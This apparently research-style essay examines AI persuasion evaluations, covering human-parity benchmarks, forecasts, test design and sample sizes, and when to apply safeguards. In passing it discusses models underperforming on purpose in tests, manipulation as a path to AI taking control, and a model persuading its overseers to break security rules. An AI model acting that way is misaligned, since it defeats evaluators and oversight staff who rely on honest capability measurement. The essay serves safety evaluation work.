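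Parity with people is a better trigger in AI research than in persuasion because it leads more directly to the feared outcome. If a model can do the work of Google's researchers at a similar cost, Google can run many copies and speed up AI progress. Parity with a canvasser has a less direct effect because the model still needs voters to respond to it.

### Two forecasts about persuasion

In *Persuasion Tools* (November 2020), Kokotajlo speculated that progress in AI persuasion would be "gradual and slow" and that defences would improve too. The result would be some decline in how well society reasons, "but not a massive one".

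The part about speed looks wrong. Less than four and a half years later, AI had probably overtaken champion debaters in text conversation. The part about consequences looks more accurate, since nobody has found a large effect on elections so far. But this seems to be because most people ignore campaign messages, as they did long before AI. There is little sign of the improved defences Kokotajlo expected.

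In October 2023, Sam Altman predicted that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman in general intelligence. His prediction came true if "superhuman" means beating the best available people in a short typed conversation. AI probably passed that point in March 2025, when it was still far from superhuman at many other things, including forecasting.

Two months after Altman's forecast, his company, OpenAI, published a much stricter standard. Its Critical level, which it described as a "superhuman persuasive threat", required a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest. No model has come close to that level. Even the most persuasive combination that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found in 2025 moved people who initially disagreed by an estimated 26 points out of 100, on policy questions where they had little to lose. A model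 could be more persuasive than every human and still fail with most listeners, because the best human persuaders usually fail too. By Linch's broader definition of persuasion, AI was still below the median professional in October 2026, and Altman's forecast remains unresolved.

### What a parity result needs

To forecast from a report that a model "matches humans", readers need to know which humans. For chemical and biological tests, the STREAM standard calls for details such as participants' qualifications and how they were recruited. A persuasion test should report these too, along with the human persuaders' pay and preparation, and who chose the topics. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, coached champions were about twice as persuasive as random laypeople, so "human parity" could mean any level in that range. Including two groups, such as laypeople and professionals, would show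 readers how much their performance differs.

In a persuasion test, the number of listeners and the number of human persuaders both matter. If listeners' scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, getting the margin of error down to three points takes about 530 listeners for the AI and 530 for the humans, or about 190 each if the testers also use listeners' opinions from before the conversation. But if the testers hire only five professional persuaders, adding listeners mostly makes the estimate for those five more precise, and another five might have done noticeably better or worse.

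OpenAI regards any single attempt to elicit a model's best performance as a lower bound on what people may later get from it. In its 2023 framework, the company promised to test versions of a model that it had trained further for the misuse in question. Under the 2025 framework, whether it does such training depends on the access outsiders will have, for example whether it plans to release the model's parameters. Fortune quoted Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, criticising the change. Further training can matter a lot in persuasion, as the laptop-sized model that matched GPT-4o showed. Some models may also underperform on purpose. If testers can't prevent that, OpenAI advises them to assume a cautious upper limit on the model's true ability.

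Testers should also vary the match conditions, because a limit on message length and speed turned AI's lead over champion debaters into a tie. A tie that holds across several formats is much better evidence of how the AI and human persuaders compare.

Forecasting the next model's performance also requires results for earlier models, on the same topics and with similar listeners. Listeners may change between tests, perhaps because they have grown used to chatbots, so testers should rerun an old model each time. If the old model's effect has fallen by two points since the last round, a new model that matches the old model's earlier score is an improvement.

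Finally, comparisons should measure an outcome close to the harm. If GPT-4o's reply was better than 78 per cent of users' replies in the forum test, it led a typical user by about 220 Elo points. Hackenburg and colleagues measured changes in opinion, and there much newer models led random laypeople by only about 108 Elo points, assuming final answers have a standard deviation of 15 after allowing for initial opinions. The tests differ in other ways too, but a rater can prefer one argument to another even if neither changes anyone's mind. Measuring votes, payments or broken rules would be closer still to what people fear.

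### A tie with professionals, and the next generation

Suppose a developer tests its new model against professional canvassers and reports that they moved listeners equally, plus or minus 3 points. Each earlier generation had gained 2 points on the canvassers. If this continues and every test has the same margin, the results should look roughly like this:

| Generation | AI's lead (points) | 95% interval |
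|---|---|---|
| Two before | −4 | −7 to −1 |
| Previous | −2 | −5 to 1 |
| Current | 0 | −3 to 3 |
| Next | 2 | −1 to 5 |
| One after that | 4 | 1 to 7 |

A margin of error of 3 points implies a standard error of about 1.5. If the next model's true gain is 2 points, it has about a 90 per cent chance of being better than the canvassers, but the next test has only about a one in three chance of showing a statistically significant lead.

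The 90 per cent estimate assumes that the developer knows the rate of improvement exactly. The rate is much less certain if the developer has tested only the current and previous models. An error in the current test then counts twice, because a lucky score makes the current model look better and progress look faster. The forecast lead becomes 2 points plus or minus 6.7 (3 × √5), and the chance of a true lead falls to about 72 per cent. With test results from five generations on a steady line, the chance would be about 89 per cent, or a little under 80 per cent if real gains also vary between generations with a standard deviation of 2 points.

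The developer can say that its next model will probably be better than these canvassers, though the difference may be too small to detect. It has no basis for claiming that the model will do more damage, or that gains of 2 points per generation will continue as persuadable listeners run out. But it should not expect a long pause between beating professionals and beating champions, because the canvassers and the coached debaters in the real experiments were 2.8 points apart, less than two generations at this rate.

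The developer's next step depends on where it puts the burden of proof. If its rule is to apply safeguards as soon as it *cannot rule out* that AI is better, they would have taken effect with the previous model, whose interval reached 1. Waiting until AI is *shown* to be better would delay them until two generations from now. The two rules are therefore three generations apart, or eighteen months if a new generation arrives every six months. Testing four times as many listeners would be an inexpensive way to settle much of the argument over which rule to use, because it would cut the margin of error to 1.5 points and leave the rules only one generation apart.

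Both companies use the cautious rule for some other dangers. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Google likewise applies safeguards if it can't rule out that a model has reached one of its thresholds. The rule is hard to apply to persuasion, because OpenAI has no threshold for it and Google's depends on expected harm, which nobody can yet estimate well.

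### Whether to act at parity

The strongest reason to act when AI matches people is that there may be little time afterwards. AI probably overtook champion debaters within a year after Anthropic reported that AI had tied with ordinary writers, but direct evidence that it had overtaken the debaters took another fifteen months to appear. A regulator who waited for that evidence would have acted on models that were already out of date.

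Supporters of early action also point out that copies are cheap, so a model that is only as good as a professional can do the work of thousands. That is true, but it has little to do with parity, since a model half as persuasive as a canvasser would still be good value at a hundredth of the price. The estimates Simon cites also show that the saving is much smaller in practice, because most of the cost of changing votes comes from reaching people.

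Linch argues for doing significantly more about AI manipulation now, while AI is still within the human range, because superhuman manipulation could be central to many of the earliest ways AI might take control from people. AI that manipulates as well as the best humans could also do great harm, for instance by spreading false beliefs while society is trying to manage more powerful AI.

However, an alarm set at parity with human champions would have gone off in 2018, when IBM's Project Debater won one of two debates against them, and that project did not lead directly to anything further. An alarm set at parity with ordinary people would have been ringing since about 2024 and would no longer provide new information. Tadepalli sees no sign of the feared effects outside experiments. Google expects harm from manipulation to develop more slowly than some other harms and thinks society can defend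 itself, and it counts both as reasons against costly security measures.

Much of this disagreement comes from people considering different harms. For mass political persuasion, the case for waiting is good, because low reply rates show what is holding AI back and researchers can watch whether they rise. Those rates are much less reassuring about a model that tries to talk its own overseers into something. Staff at an AI company read what their models write all day, so the model already has their attention, and it may need to persuade only one of them. The closest evidence is the eight-week experiment in which a chatbot's covert arguments barely changed its regular users' views, but those arguments were brief and concerned a policy, not a request to break a rule.

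A direct test would have a model and a skilled human each spend several weeks trying to talk trained staff into breaking a real security rule, chosen so that breaking it would do no harm. A tie in that test would justify much stronger precautions than a tie in persuading people about the state pension age.

For ordinary persuasion tests, the size of the response can match the strength of the evidence. Suppose a regulator thinks a parity result has a 3 per cent chance of leading to serious harm unless someone acts. A larger test that costs a hundredth as much as the harm is worth running, because it breaks even when the chance of harm is about 1 per cent. If withholding the model costs a tenth as much as the harm, it breaks even at about 10 per cent, so the regulator should wait for evidence that people outside the laboratory are listening before taking that step.
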